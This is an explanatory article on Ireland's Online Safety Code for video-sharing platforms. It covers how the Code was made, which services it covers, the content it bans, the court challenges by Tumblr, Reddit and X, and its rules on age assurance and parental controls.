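# Ireland's Online Safety Code for video-sharing platforms

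## The Online Safety Framework and how the Code was made

The Online Safety Code is a set of binding rules for video-sharing platforms established in Ireland, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, adopted the Code on 10 October 2024 and published it on 21 October. Platforms must forbid certain kinds of harmful video, keep pornography and extreme violence away from children, give parents some control over what children watch, and deal with users' reports and complaints. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Revised Online Safety Code Q&A* (2024).

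### The regulator and its laws

The Irish parliament created the regulator through the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022, which amended the Broadcasting Act 2009. The regulator began work in March 2023, taking over the supervision of broadcasters from the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland and gaining new powers over online services. Those online powers fall under what it calls the Online Safety Framework, which consists of the Code and the Irish Act behind it, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) and the EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation.

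The Code comes from Article 28b of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's law on television and on-demand video, which the EU extended to video-sharing platforms in 2018. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve through their own national rules. The first paragraph of Article 28b, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quoted in *Commission v Ireland* (2024), requires platforms to take "appropriate measures" to protect children from videos and advertising that may impair their "physical, mental or moral development". Platforms must also protect the general public from incitement to violence or hatred, and from material whose distribution is a crime under EU law, namely provocation to terrorism, child sexual abuse material, and racist and xenophobic offences. Ireland gave effect to this through section 139K of the amended 2009 Act, which requires the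 regulator to make online safety codes. The regulator therefore had to write a code and could decide only how detailed to make it.

The DSA applies directly in every member state, without national rules of this kind, and covers all types of illegal content on many kinds of online intermediary, whether or not video is involved. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create, for instance to elections or public health. The regulator has enforced the DSA in Ireland since 17 February 2024. The Terrorist Content Online Regulation is much narrower. *Irish High Court decisions bring clarity with victory for Coimisiún na Meán*, by the law firm DLA Piper, described the regulator's work on a procedure to help social media platforms, web hosts and cloud services determine whether they have been exposed to terrorist content and what they must then do about it. A terrorist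 propaganda video on TikTok falls under all three sets of rules, while an illegal text post on an online marketplace falls under the DSA alone.

An Irish code can govern services used across the EU because of the country-of-origin principle. The High Court judge Siobhán Phelan (2024) explained in *Tumblr Incorporated v Commisiun na Mean* that a media provider answers only to the rules of the member state where it is established, and may offer its service throughout the Union if it follows them. The Directive has its own rules for deciding which state has jurisdiction over a video-sharing platform, and many of the biggest platforms have their EU base in Dublin. Ireland therefore regulates them "for the whole of Europe", in the words of the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland fined €2.5 million over directive delay* (2024), so the Code governs TikTok even when someone uses it in Lisbon.

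### Which services count

Under the Directive, a video-sharing platform is a service devoted to providing programmes or user-made videos to the public, where the provider has no editorial responsibility for the videos but decides how to organise them, for example with a ranking algorithm. A service counts as "devoted" to video if video is its principal purpose, the principal purpose of a section that can stand apart from the rest, or an "essential functionality" of the whole. YouTube clearly qualifies, but social networks are harder to classify because they mix video with text and pictures. According to the recitals, the Directive is not meant to regulate social media as such, and it does not cover a service if video is only an ancillary or minor part of it.

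The European Commission issued guidelines on this test in July 2020, and the Irish regulator must have regard to them. They contain about fifteen indicators in four groups: how video relates to the service's main business, how much video there is and how much people watch, whether the provider earns money from it, and what tools make it more visible or attractive. No single indicator is necessary. A service meets the test if enough of them together suggest that video is more than ancillary or minor.

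Designation is the formal step that makes a service eligible for a code. The regulator first designated the whole category of video-sharing platforms under Irish jurisdiction, with effect from 11 September 2023. It then designated ten individual services, starting with Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, Udemy and YouTube on 22 December 2023 and adding Pinterest, Reddit, Tumblr and X a week later. The Act obliges it to name any service that appears to meet the definition. Tumblr and Reddit asked the High Court to quash their designations, and both lost on 20 June 2024.

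Tumblr's case shows that a service can be designated as a video-sharing platform even when little of its content is video. Tumblr is a microblogging site, and videos made up 3.4% of the content that its EU users posted. Fewer than 1% of monthly active users posted a video in a given month, and the average active user watched about 32 seconds of video a day. Tumblr argued that video was therefore a minor or ancillary part of the service. The regulator agreed that these quantities did not by themselves support designation, but it designated Tumblr based on other indicators. For example, it had seen videos in Tumblr's various feeds, and it treated the advertisements placed around them as a way of earning money from video indirectly.

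Phelan found no error in this. The amount of video is relevant to the test but not decisive, and even Tumblr's modest share came to 89,566 new videos a month in the EU. Phelan decided only that the regulator, as an expert body, was entitled to conclude from the evidence before it that Tumblr's essential functionality was devoted to video sharing. She declined to substitute her own assessment, so DLA Piper overstated the judgment when it summarised this conclusion as the court's own holding. If the regulator had looked at the same figures and left Tumblr alone, that decision might also have survived review, and borderline services still have no threshold for judging whether they are covered.

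Reddit, a site of user-run discussion forums, brought a challenge on different grounds. Its two main arguments were that Ireland has no jurisdiction over a US company and that the regulator had wrongly counted videos stored on other sites that play inside Reddit posts (Phelan, 2024, *Reddit Incorporated v Commisiun na Mean*). The judge rejected the first argument because Reddit has a subsidiary, Reddit Ireland Limited, that provides it with support services. The Directive treats a provider based outside the EU as established in a member state if it has a related company there. According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, she found that the subsidiary had a "stable and effective link" with the Irish economy. She also reasoned that Reddit's reading would let platforms with very large European audiences avoid effective regulation.

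On the second argument, she held that an embedded video counts if it plays on Reddit, wherever the file is stored, because Reddit is where the user watches it. She also upheld the regulator's decision to treat plain hyperlinks differently. Neither holding was needed to decide the case, because the videos on Reddit's own servers were enough to justify designation.

### Why the Code reached only nine named services

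A code does not apply to a designated service until the regulator makes a second decision, called a determination. Coimisiún na Meán (2024) noted that it has to consult the provider first. In October 2024 it applied the Code to the category as a whole and to nine of the ten named services. It said only that it had "not reached a determination" on the tenth, without naming the service or giving a reason. The missing service was Reddit, which had by then obtained leave to appeal, as Pinsent Masons' *Reddit's challenge to Online Safety Code designation to be appealed* reported. The appeal probably explains the omission. It is less clear which obligations Reddit avoided as a result, because the determination for the category covers every video-sharing platform under Irish jurisdiction, and on the High Court's reasoning Reddit was one.

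Reddit's EU service now comes from a Dutch company, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Revocation of Designation Notice* (2025) withdrew the platform's designation from 22 May 2025 because the provider was no longer under Irish jurisdiction. Eric Munch of the European Audiovisual Observatory noted that this does not mean the original designation was incorrect. The Directive also binds the Netherlands, so Reddit is presumably now subject to Dutch rules instead. Still, after arguing unsuccessfully that the Code should not apply to it, Reddit left the Code's reach by changing which of its entities provides the service. Any other designated platform could in principle do the same. As of 12 September 2025, Coimisiún na Meán's *Register of designated online services* listed the other nine platforms. Eight have providers with Dublin addresses, while the provider of the ninth, Tumblr, has an address in San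 Francisco.

### Consultations, evidence and surveys

The regulator started work on the Code before it had designated any platforms. On 11 July 2023 it published a call for inputs with 23 questions, and by September it had 55 replies, some of which influenced the draft. Civil society groups, for instance, wanted platforms to decide on certain reports of harmful content within minutes or hours. Industry respondents objected to rigid deadlines because the time needed depends on the complexity of the case, the language and the quality of the report. Coimisiún na Meán's *Consultation Document* (2023), which contained the first draft, proposed a compromise in which platforms would set their own targets, publish them and report on how well they met them, and the regulator might revisit the matter if the results were poor.

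It also commissioned evidence. PA Consulting, a consultancy, reviewed existing Irish and international studies and arranged them in ten harm profiles:

- bullying and humiliation
- the promotion of eating disorders
- self-harm and suicide
- other content that impairs children's development
- incitement to hatred or violence
- the unlawful identification of victims, suspects or vulnerable people
- terrorism
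- child sexual abuse
- harassment, including the sharing of intimate images without consent
- harmful advertising

This was a review of other people's research, with the gaps of that research, and it produced no new measurements.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Final Decision* (2024) gives the main new figures from two telephone surveys by the polling company Ipsos B&A. In the past year, 62% of respondents had come across a social media video that upset them, made them uncomfortable or left some other bad feeling, and 36% had done so in the past week. Most respondents (87%) thought social media companies did too little to keep users safe, and 78% were very concerned about harm to children.

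The regulator cited these answers among its grounds for concluding that harmful content is widely available online, but they support that conclusion only weakly. The question was about a feeling, and news footage of a war can upset a viewer as much as anything the Code restricts. The interviewers also spoke only to people aged 18 and over, so the figures on children reflect adults' fears for them. Although 82% of respondents called automatic detection of harmful content essential, their support is not evidence that it works. Because the polling firm used nationally representative samples, the surveys are fairly good evidence that Irish adults were uneasy and thought little of the platforms' own efforts.

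The regulator published the draft on 8 December 2023. Niamh Hodnett, the Online Safety Commissioner, introduced it as a move away from "an era of self-regulation". The regulator extended the deadline for comments from 19 to 31 January 2024 and received 1,398 submissions from members of the public, government departments, charities, industry, foreign regulators and academics. It also had to consult its Youth Advisory Committee, at least half of whose members are under 25. The committee discussed the draft on 17 January and the Code's application to platforms on 28 May.

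### Why recommender systems were left to the DSA

Along with the draft, the regulator consulted on "supplementary measures" for a possible later version of the Code. One was that platforms should draw up safety plans for their recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos to show each user. The regulator had said from the start that it did not intend these measures for the first Code, and they are not in it.

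Respondents to both consultations objected that leaving recommender systems out of the Code omits a main route by which harmful videos reach people. The regulator's own evidence supports them. PA Consulting found that recommender systems can enable harm in seven of its ten profiles, compared with six for content moderation policies and processes, which the Code does address. It is also odd that the Code has no rules on how a provider's algorithm organises videos, since a service counts as a video-sharing platform partly because its provider organises them, by algorithm or otherwise.

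In the *Final Decision*, the regulator confirmed its view that recommender systems "can play a significant role in creating harm", but replied that the DSA was the better instrument for addressing it. Under the DSA, platforms must disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and let users change them. Very large platforms must also assess and reduce the risks arising from these systems' design, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological one. Platforms must ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for children. When the regulator published the Code, it was assisting the European Commission with open investigations into TikTok and Meta that partly concerned recommender systems.

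This answer is legally reasonable, since separate Irish duties on the same software could have duplicated or conflicted with the European ones. But it gives the Irish regulator less control, because the European Commission leads those investigations and the regulator supports them, whereas the regulator can enforce the Code itself. The DSA's heaviest duties also apply only to the very large platforms. How well this approach works depends on what the Commission's cases achieve.

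### A fine from Luxembourg and three months of silence

While the regulator was reviewing the submissions, Ireland lost a case over its delay in writing the revised Directive into national law. The deadline for member states was 19 September 2020. Ireland notified its Act on 2 March 2023, four months after the European Commission had sued. On 29 February 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Ireland to pay a lump sum of €2.5 million, plus €10,000 for each further day the breach lasted. It called the failure "definitely serious" because the missing rules were meant to protect children from harmful content and the public from incitement. Passing the Act had not ended the breach because, as Ireland conceded, several provisions still depended on rules or codes from the new regulator.

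Ireland had argued that part of the delay should not count, because EU law requires member states to notify draft rules on online services in advance and then wait, normally for three months, while the European Commission and other states consider them. The Court rejected this argument because Ireland had notified its bill in December 2020, after the deadline had passed. The penalties were well below what the Commission had asked for, which was nearly €5 million for the period to mid-March 2023, €4,400 a day after that, and a continuing penalty of €26,400 a day. In its *Statement in relation to fines imposed by the Court of Justice* (2024), the Government of Ireland accepted the judgment and made the same point about the size of the fines.

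On 27 May 2024 the regulator published a revised draft of the Code and notified it to the European Commission. This began the Code's own waiting period, which ended on 28 August. If the breach continued throughout, those three months cost Ireland about €930,000 at the Court's daily rate. Two industry bodies, CCIA Europe and Technology Ireland, sent comments, as did the Children's Rights Alliance and the youth organisation Foróige. The European Commission and the member states sent none, so the regulator was free to adopt the text. The lack of comments from them was not a ruling that the Code complies with EU law, and X later challenged the Code in court.

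### From the first draft to the final text

The regulator made only two small drafting corrections after the notification, so the substantive changes date from between December 2023 and May 2024. The largest is structural. The December draft went from introductory material to definitions and then to detailed duties. Coimisiún na Meán's *Online Safety Code* adds a new section 10, containing the Directive's general duties, before the definitions. Part A ends with that section, and the detailed duties form Part B.

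The final Code also uses simpler terms. The draft had divided content into "illegal" and "regulated" kinds, each harmful either to children or to the general public. The final Code mainly refers to restricted content, which platforms must forbid, and adult-only video content, meaning pornography and gross or gratuitous violence, which they may allow if children cannot normally see it. It requires parental controls only on platforms whose terms admit users under 16, whereas the draft would have required them on all platforms.

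Industry respondents wanted the Code to cover only videos, not the captions and comments attached to them. The regulator refused, giving the example of a harmless video of a famous person from an ethnic minority, which does harm once it attracts comments that incite hatred. Part B covers such comments.

Part A of the Code restates the Directive's aims as general duties that apply "as appropriate", so a provider chooses measures to suit the size and nature of its service, and the regulator makes the final decision on whether they are good enough. Part B sets out specific things that a platform must do or forbid. Providers had until 19 November 2024 to comply with Part A and until 21 July 2025 to comply with Part B.

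## Harmful content: what platforms must forbid, and X's court challenge

The main prohibition in Part B concerns restricted content, which Coimisiún na Meán defined in section 11 of the Code with a closed list:

- video by which a person bullies or humiliates someone else
- video that promotes or encourages behaviour characteristic of an eating or feeding disorder
- video that promotes or encourages self-harm or suicide, including dangerous challenges
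- video that makes available knowledge of methods of self-harm or suicide
- incitement to violence or hatred against a group or one of its members
- video whose distribution is a crime under EU law, namely public provocation to terrorism, child sexual abuse material, or racist and xenophobic offences

Disinformation is not on the list. The regulator can propose further categories of harm, but the responsible minister has to approve them.

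The ban on incitement covers more than Irish criminal law does. Its protected grounds come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and include political opinion, property and birth as well as race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The regulator's guidance cites an Irish offence from a 1989 Act, which has a shorter list of grounds that omits political opinion. A platform must therefore forbid a video that incites hatred of a political party's members, even though posting it is not a crime under that Act.

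### The risk test

Videos of bullying, eating disorders, self-harm and suicide methods are restricted only if they meet a risk test. The content must create either "any risk to a person's life" or a risk of significant harm to someone's physical or mental health, where the harm is reasonably foreseeable. The foreseeability condition applies only to harm to health, so even a small risk to life is enough. The person at risk may be an adult. Incitement and the EU crimes have no risk test, so a platform must forbid a call to violence even if nobody is likely to act on it.

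As written, the test exempts a good deal of material, such as a clip of friends teasing one another, but the regulator's guidance narrows that exemption. Coimisiún na Meán's *Online Safety Guidance Materials* (2024) tells platforms to have "strong reasons" before concluding that a video in one of these categories does not meet the test, and to treat harm as reasonably foreseeable unless there is strong evidence to the contrary. It also allows them to leave the test out of their terms and ban the categories outright.

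The guidance is not binding, but a moderator who follows it will rarely keep a borderline video. A provider can be fined for failing to enforce its ban, but the Code has no penalty for removing too much. The main check on excessive removal is the DSA, which requires platforms to apply their terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights.

### Terms, reports and suspensions

The Code works through the contract between a platform and its users. It does not make bullying videos illegal or impose duties on the people who post them. Under section 12.1, a platform must ban uploading or sharing restricted content in its terms, and under section 12.6 it must apply those terms. Platforms have no separate duty to remove a particular video and no deadline for doing so, although under the guidance they should act "rapidly" once content meets the risk test. The December 2023 draft proposed that platforms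 set their own targets for handling reports, but the final text omits this.

Under section 5.3, nothing in the Code requires general monitoring of what users upload, which the DSA prohibits member states from imposing. Much therefore depends on reports from users. Section 15 requires a transparent and user-friendly way to report restricted content. Platforms must explain what they did in response to a report and tell people how to complain if they disagree.

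Section 16 requires platforms to have procedures for handling complaints about reporting, age assurance, content rating and parental controls. It excludes decisions that users can already contest through the DSA's complaints system, including decisions on whether to remove a post. This is hard to reconcile with section 15, which requires platforms to direct users to the Code's own procedure if they are dissatisfied with the response to their report. Someone whose report TikTok rejects would probably have to use the DSA system. Platforms must also report to the regulator on how they handle users' complaints, normally every three months.

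If a user frequently breaks the bans, the platform must, where appropriate, suspend their service for a reasonable period after a warning. The Code does not specify how many breaches count as frequent. The platform must consider each case on its facts and take account of freedom of expression and other rights. These duties apply only where DSA measures do not already cover the consequences for the user. The DSA requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, so the Irish rule matters most for harmful but lawful content.

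Coimisiún na Meán supervises platforms' systems and does not decide what happens to individual posts, describing itself as "not a content moderator nor appeals body". A parent can report a bullying video to its contact centre but should not expect it to order the video's removal. Staff use complaints to look for wider failures, which they can pass to the supervision or enforcement teams.

### A caption, a dare and a war video

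The ban extends to text, symbols, images and captions that accompany a user's video and are "indissociable" from it, and the platform must judge them together with the video. For example, a pupil might post a clip of a classmate singing at a school concert, which breaks no rule. If another pupil reposts it with a caption that mocks the singer's weight and tells her to kill herself, the repost is restricted because the caption bullies her and creates a risk to her life, but the original is not. Software that recognises copies of a known video would treat both posts the same way, so it would either wrongly restrict the original or wrongly allow the repost.

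A video daring teenagers to ride on the roof of a moving train is restricted even if nobody in it wants to get hurt. The self-harm category expressly includes content that encourages behaviour "prejudicial to the health or safety of children", and the risk to life is obvious. A dare to eat a very hot chilli is harder to classify because the platform must decide whether significant harm is foreseeable. A news report that shows the train video to warn parents falls outside the category because it does not encourage anyone to copy the stunt.

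Section 12.12, the public-interest clause, can apply to war footage, such as a video of bodies in the street uploaded by a resident of a bombed city. The video may be adult-only video content, which a platform can either ban or allow behind effective age assurance. Under the clause, however, section 12 does not preclude violent or distressing imagery shared as a contribution to civic discourse on a matter of public interest, provided that children cannot ordinarily see it. The platform can use appropriate measures "such as content rating, age assurance or parental controls", which suggests that something lighter than an age check may sometimes be enough.

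The clause protects a platform that chooses to carry the video but gives the resident no right to have it carried, so a platform may still ban all graphic violence. If someone adds a voice-over urging attacks on civilians of a particular nationality, the same footage becomes incitement and would be hard to defend as civic discourse. The clause covers only violent or distressing imagery. An interview in which a survivor calmly describes a method of suicide may contain no such imagery, and if so, its public value does not exempt it from the risk test.

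### Whether viewers' comments count

The definition of indissociable content mentions captions but not comments, yet the regulator's Q&A gives "comments or captions" as its example. This is consistent with the regulator's earlier refusal to limit the Code to videos. At a meeting of its Youth Advisory Committee, the regulator went further and said that any image, text or symbol on a profile is within scope, subject to case-by-case assessment (Coimisiún na Meán, 2024).

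The definition can support the regulator's reading. A comment is text that accompanies a video, and the Code does not require the same person to have posted both. The word "indissociable", which the Code does not define, may count against this reading because a platform can delete a comment without touching the video. But a platform can usually delete a caption too, and the definition expressly includes captions, so the word cannot simply mean technically inseparable.

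A more workable test would be whether the text depends on the video for its meaning. "Someone should do this to her" under a clip of an assault would count, but a quarrel about football in the same thread would not. The regulator has not adopted this test, and it is safer for platforms to treat comments as covered. Even if comments are covered, the definition is limited to text accompanying a "user-generated video", whereas the ban on videos also covers programmes from media companies. The ban may therefore not apply to abuse posted under a broadcaster's documentary, even though it would apply to the same abuse under a user's clip.

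### Advertising

Section 13 sets parallel rules for commercial advertising, including sponsorship and product placement. A platform must not sell or arrange prohibited advertisements, and its terms must forbid users to post them, for example under an influencer's private deal with a brand. Prohibited advertisements include those involving incitement or the EU crimes, those for tobacco, e-cigarettes or prescription medicines, those that promote discrimination, and those that exploit children's inexperience to make them buy something. The risk test does not apply. Alcohol advertising is permitted if it is not aimed at children, does not encourage excessive drinking and cannot normally be seen by children. Users must declare advertising in their videos, and the platform must clearly tell viewers about it. The suspension rules are the same as for other content. Political advertising is outside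 the Code.

### X's case against the ban

X asked the High Court to quash the ban on restricted content in section 12.1, the suspension rules in sections 12 and 13, and the decision to apply the Code to its platform. The judgment in *X Internet Unlimited Company v Coimisiún Na Meán* (Bradley, 2025) records two main arguments.

One of X's arguments concerned the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. The Directive's duty to protect minors refers to Article 6a(1), which aims to ensure that minors will not normally see or hear content that may impair their development. X read this as permitting controls on access, such as age checks, but not a ban. The Code also keeps the content from adults, even where it is lawful, so X concluded that the regulator had gone beyond what the Directive allows.

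X also argued that the DSA already covered these subjects. Article 14 regulates platforms' terms and conditions, and other articles deal with suspensions. Because the DSA is a full harmonisation measure, member states generally cannot add their own rules on the subjects it covers. X therefore argued that a national regulator could not dictate what a platform's terms prohibit or add its own suspension process.

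Barry Murphy, a senior safety executive at X, said in evidence that the ban would remove videos that pose no risk to minors and may contribute to civic discourse, while equivalent material would stay lawful and available on services that the regulator's codes don't cover. The public-interest clause only partly addresses the first complaint, because it is limited to violent or distressing imagery.

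Technology Ireland (2024), the industry body, had raised similar objections while the draft was before the European Commission. It added that the Directive's list of appropriate measures does not mention suspending accounts, and that the DSA requires reporting systems only for illegal content. Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator, answered the objection to the ban in its *Response to Consultation and Decision* (2024). It argued that access controls are not enough, because adults may show the content to minors or help them reach it even on a platform with strict controls. It considered that the "significant risk" to minors required a stricter approach than the one for adult-only content.

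Controls are also imperfect for pornography, which the Code allows behind age checks, so the regulator's case rests on how much harm the content does when a child gets through. This is persuasive for suicide methods, where a single viewing could contribute to a death. For bullying, a better argument, missing from the reply, is that the victim is often the person in the video, and checking viewers' ages does not protect a child whom adults are watching and mocking.

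The ban is harder to justify where only adults are at risk, because the Directive's duty to protect the general public does not cover lawful content about eating disorders or self-harm. The regulator relied instead on the harms listed in the Irish Act, which it said can affect both minors and the general public. That does not settle whether EU law allows the ban in such cases.

### The High Court's answer

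The judge, Conleth Bradley, rejected the challenge on 29 July 2025, eight days after the deadline for Part B. He based his answer to the DSA argument on Article 2(4), which preserves other EU laws that specify or complement the DSA, including the Directive. He held that X had given too little weight to this relationship, that the DSA had not "displaced or substantially curtailed" the Directive, and that neither the ban nor the suspension rules conflicted with Article 14.

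The Irish Times' *X loses High Court challenge brought against Coimisiún na Meán safety code* (2025) reported that he also found the Code did not go beyond what the Directive permits. According to CaseMine's *Complementary not Conflict*, a commentary on the judgment, he reasoned that the Directive expressly provides for restrictions in platforms' terms and gives member states discretion over which measures are appropriate. On this account, Article 14 governs how platforms present and enforce their restrictions, while other EU laws can determine what they restrict. The commentary gives the wrong start date for Part B, so its finer details may also be unreliable.

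The ruling is stronger on the DSA, because the DSA itself preserves the Directive. But that only helps the regulator if the Directive authorises the ban. The provision that lets member states require protective terms does not make clear whether those terms may exclude lawful content for adults when the stated aim is to protect children.

### Six questions for the Court of Appeal

Under Irish law, X could appeal only if the High Court certified that its decision turned on a legal question of exceptional importance to the public, and that the public interest favoured letting a higher court hear it. Bradley (2026) granted the certificate on 20 January 2026 in *X Internet Unlimited Company -v- Coimisiún Na Meán (No. 2)*. A judge deciding whether to grant a certificate does not assess the appeal's chances, so granting it does not mean that he doubted his own ruling.

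CaseMine's *Certified-Point Appeals under s.38 Broadcasting Act 2009* sets out the six questions in pairs. All of them ask what the regulator may do in light of the DSA:

- Questions one and two ask whether it may require platforms' terms to preclude restricted content, instead of requiring control of access.
- Questions three and four ask whether it may do so even where the risk under the risk test may be to a child or an adult.
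- Questions five and six ask whether it may adopt the rules on suspension.

The questions also cover an alternative legal basis, Article 28b(6) of the Directive, which lets member states impose stricter or more detailed measures than those the Directive lists. This could provide a basis for the ban if the listed measures do not. But Article 28b(6) requires such measures to comply with other EU law, so X could still argue that the DSA prevents the ban.

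The Court of Appeal can rule only on the certified points and make the orders that follow from them. It had set no hearing date when The Journal's *X granted permission to bring Court of Appeal case* reported the certificate in January 2026, and it appears not to have ruled by early December. In October, X lost a separate High Court case about the regulator's treatment of user complaints (The Irish Times, *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026).

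If X wins, section 7 allows the court to strike out any unlawful provision and leave the rest of the Code in force. Platforms would still have to protect children under Part A. The regulator could then require them to put videos promoting self-harm or eating disorders behind effective age checks, as the Code already does for pornography.

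## Age checks for adult content and parental controls

Section 11 of the Code defines adult-only video content as video consisting of pornography, or of realistic representations of "gross or gratuitous violence or acts of cruelty" or their effects. A platform may show this content to adults if it keeps children away from it.

Unlike the ban on restricted content, the definition of adult content covers only moving images, so it can include a silent two-second clip but not a pornographic photograph. The Code does not define pornography, so platforms have to decide how to distinguish it from sex education or art. The word "realistic" probably covers a convincing torture scene in a horror film, even though nobody was hurt, but not a cartoon.

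### Forbid it, or label it and check ages

Under section 12.2, each platform's terms must either forbid adult-only video content or require anyone who uploads it to rate it as unsuitable for children. A platform that allows the content must also provide an easy-to-use rating system that tags the video for viewers (section 12.11) and use effective age assurance so that children, meaning anyone under 18, cannot "normally" see the content (section 12.10). A platform that bans pornography but allows gratuitous gore has not forbidden all adult-only content, so it must meet both requirements.

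The December 2023 draft would have had uploaders indicate the age for which a video was suitable. Respondents objected that detailed age ratings might be unworkable given the volume of user uploads, and that letting every user rate every video would invite abuse. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, settled on a single adult-only label that only the uploader applies, as set out in the *Response to Consultation* that accompanied the revised draft in May 2024.

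The system is weakest when an uploader doesn't apply the label. This breaks the platform's terms, but children may see the video before the platform acts. The platform's duty under section 12.10 applies whether or not the video is labelled, so a platform that relied on uploaders alone would struggle to argue that its measures are effective. But the ban on general monitoring duties stops the regulator from requiring the platform to inspect every upload. The Code does not specify how much searching for unlabelled videos is enough.

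"Normally" means that the protection need not be perfect, so an age check that a determined teenager occasionally defeats may still comply. The regulator rejected self-declaration because children can easily get around it by typing a false birthday.

### What counts as an age check

Age assurance covers any process that estimates or verifies a user's age to restrict access. Age verification relies on evidence, such as a passport, or a credit card in a country that issues them only to adults. Age estimation relies on indirect signs, and software may use artificial intelligence to analyse a face, study how an account is used, or set a language test or puzzle. The guidance also lists confirmation by another account holder who has already been verified, and reliance on a check by a different service. It includes self-declaration too, but the Code does not accept this as effective on its own.

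Part A of the Code uses the term "age verification" because the Directive does, but a footnote extends it to include age estimation. In Part A, the term therefore means roughly what Part B calls "age assurance".

The platform chooses the method and may hire another company to run it. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, then judges the result. Under its guidance, a measure is effective when it is "capable of achieving the relevant protection". The regulator also expects a good method to be accurate, fair to all users, secure, easy to use and hard to bypass, and not to cut children off from suitable material. A platform can argue that a required measure is impracticable or disproportionate for a service of its size and nature, but must prove this to the regulator.

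### The wider duty in Part A

Section 10.6(f) requires age verification for any content that may impair children's physical, mental or moral development, a much larger category than adult-only content. According to the guidance, what falls into this category varies from child to child. A frightening film clip, for example, might disturb a six-year-old but not a sixteen-year-old. However, like the rest of Part A, the duty applies only "as appropriate", and the strictest measures are for the most harmful content.

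Neither part of the Code expressly requires an age check when someone opens an account. The December draft would have required platforms with a minimum age to detect underage users and close their accounts. The regulator agreed that underage accounts can lead to harm, but it dropped this requirement because checks at sign-up might interfere with the privacy and free expression of adults and older children. It relied instead on the Code's other protections, the DSA and its own supervision.

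In October 2024, Coimisiún na Meán observed that anyone could open an account on the ten services it had named by then and give any age they liked, if the service asked for one at all. An 11-year-old who claims to be 18 will still face the age check on adult-only videos if the platform's system works, but may miss every protection that depends on the platform knowing that the user is a child.

### Parental controls

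Section 14 applies to platforms whose terms admit users under 16. Their parental controls must let a parent or guardian do at least four things:

- stop the child from watching videos uploaded or shared by people the child doesn't know
- stop people the child doesn't know from watching the child's videos
- block videos and advertisements by words in their description or by their metadata, the information attached to the file
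- set time limits on watching videos

The platform must explain parental controls to users, including children, draw attention to them, and offer them when a new user signs up. Under the guidance, the platform should also verify that the person using the controls is a parent or guardian, and tell the child when restrictions or monitoring change.

The first control could remove most of what there is to watch on a service whose feed consists mainly of strangers' videos. Word filters miss videos with innocent or misspelt descriptions. The draft also had a separate control for live-streaming, which the regulator removed, saying that the Code covers live video like any other. It acknowledged, however, that live video carries particular risks because platforms find it hard to deal with harm in real time.

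Respondents to the consultation pointed out that some parents are absent, or are themselves the source of the harm. The regulator accepted that parental controls do not make a service safe. Platforms must provide these controls, but the regulator's guidance only encourages them to give all children comparable protection through default settings.

### Three kinds of service

The Part B duties fall differently on three hypothetical services.

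| Part B duty | Allows pornography, admits 13-year-olds | Forbids adult-only video, admits 13-year-olds | Mainly pornography, adults only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaders rate adult-only videos | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effective age assurance | Yes | No | Yes |
| Terms bar children from the service | No | No | Yes |
| Parental controls | Yes | Yes | No |

A service in the first column has the most to do. It does not have to check every user's age, since it can hide adult-only videos until a user proves to be an adult. If it has a separate section for pornography, section 12.3 requires its terms to bar children from that section. X falls into this column because it allows adult-only content and admits under-16s, as Irish Legal News' *Coimisiún na Meán commences investigation into X under Online Safety Code* noted.

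Part B does not require the second service to check ages. If a pornographic clip gets past its moderators, the service has to rely on enforcing its ban, and on whatever Part A requires of it, to keep a 13-year-old from seeing the clip.

An age check at the entrance is the obvious solution for the third service, because nearly all its content is adult-only. Its terms must also make adult users responsible for keeping children off their accounts. Labelling every video would add little, and the service could argue that the duty to do so is disproportionate. By contrast, a service that admits only adults but forbids adult-only video needs neither age assurance nor parental controls under Part B, even if its only barrier is a tick-box.

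### Privacy

EDRi, a network of more than 50 digital rights groups, called age verification dangerous in its comments on the draft code (*Irish Media Regulator must address dangerous age verification*, 2024). A newspaper columnist accused the regulator of planning a register of pornography users. Jeremy Godfrey, the regulator's executive chairperson, denied this in January 2024 (*Letter to editor regarding age verification and media commentary*). He wrote that only people who wanted to watch pornography would need a check. Platforms would also have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

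The reply rebuts the claim about cat videos, but it does less to reassure adults who watch lawful pornography and fear a leak that connects it with their names. Section 17.2 prohibits platforms from using children's personal data gathered through age checks and parental controls for commercial purposes, such as direct marketing, profiling or behavioural advertising. For example, if a face scan estimates that a user is 14, the platform cannot use that result to sell advertising aimed at 14-year-olds. The section does not cover adults' data, though many of the people who go through a check for pornography will be adults. Their protection depends on the GDPR and on how little information the chosen method collects.

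### Accuracy and checks by the operating system

During the 2024 consultation on applying the Code, one respondent argued that age assurance, especially methods that protect privacy, was still at an early stage and that few vendors offered it. The regulator replied that the prospect of better technology does not excuse platforms from protecting children now.

Age estimation involves a trade-off between keeping children out and protecting young adults' privacy. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a face-analysis tool is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the platform admits everyone whose estimated age is 18 or over, about a quarter of 16-year-olds get in. If it raises the threshold to 25, only about one 16-year-old in 700 gets in, but it also turns away 95% of 20-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds. These adults would then have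 to give up some privacy by showing a document or proving their age in some other way.

The Code sets no acceptable error rate for age checks. The draft would have required platforms to evaluate the accuracy of their checks, set targets for correct identifications, estimate how many of their users were children and report every three months. The regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, removed these duties for "further deliberation". Its *Response to Consultation and Final Decision* (2024) records that it also removed error rates from the guidance. The regulator can still demand the data from platforms, but without a published benchmark, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a method is good enough.

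Estimating age from behaviour raises concerns. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned in a 2026 report that age inference systems may miss significant numbers of child users, according to Hayes and Casey (2026) in *Divergent timelines emerge on youth digital access*. Such inference is close to behavioural profiling, which the Irish guidance lists as a possible technique, but a platform that relied on it alone to control access to pornography would be taking a risk.

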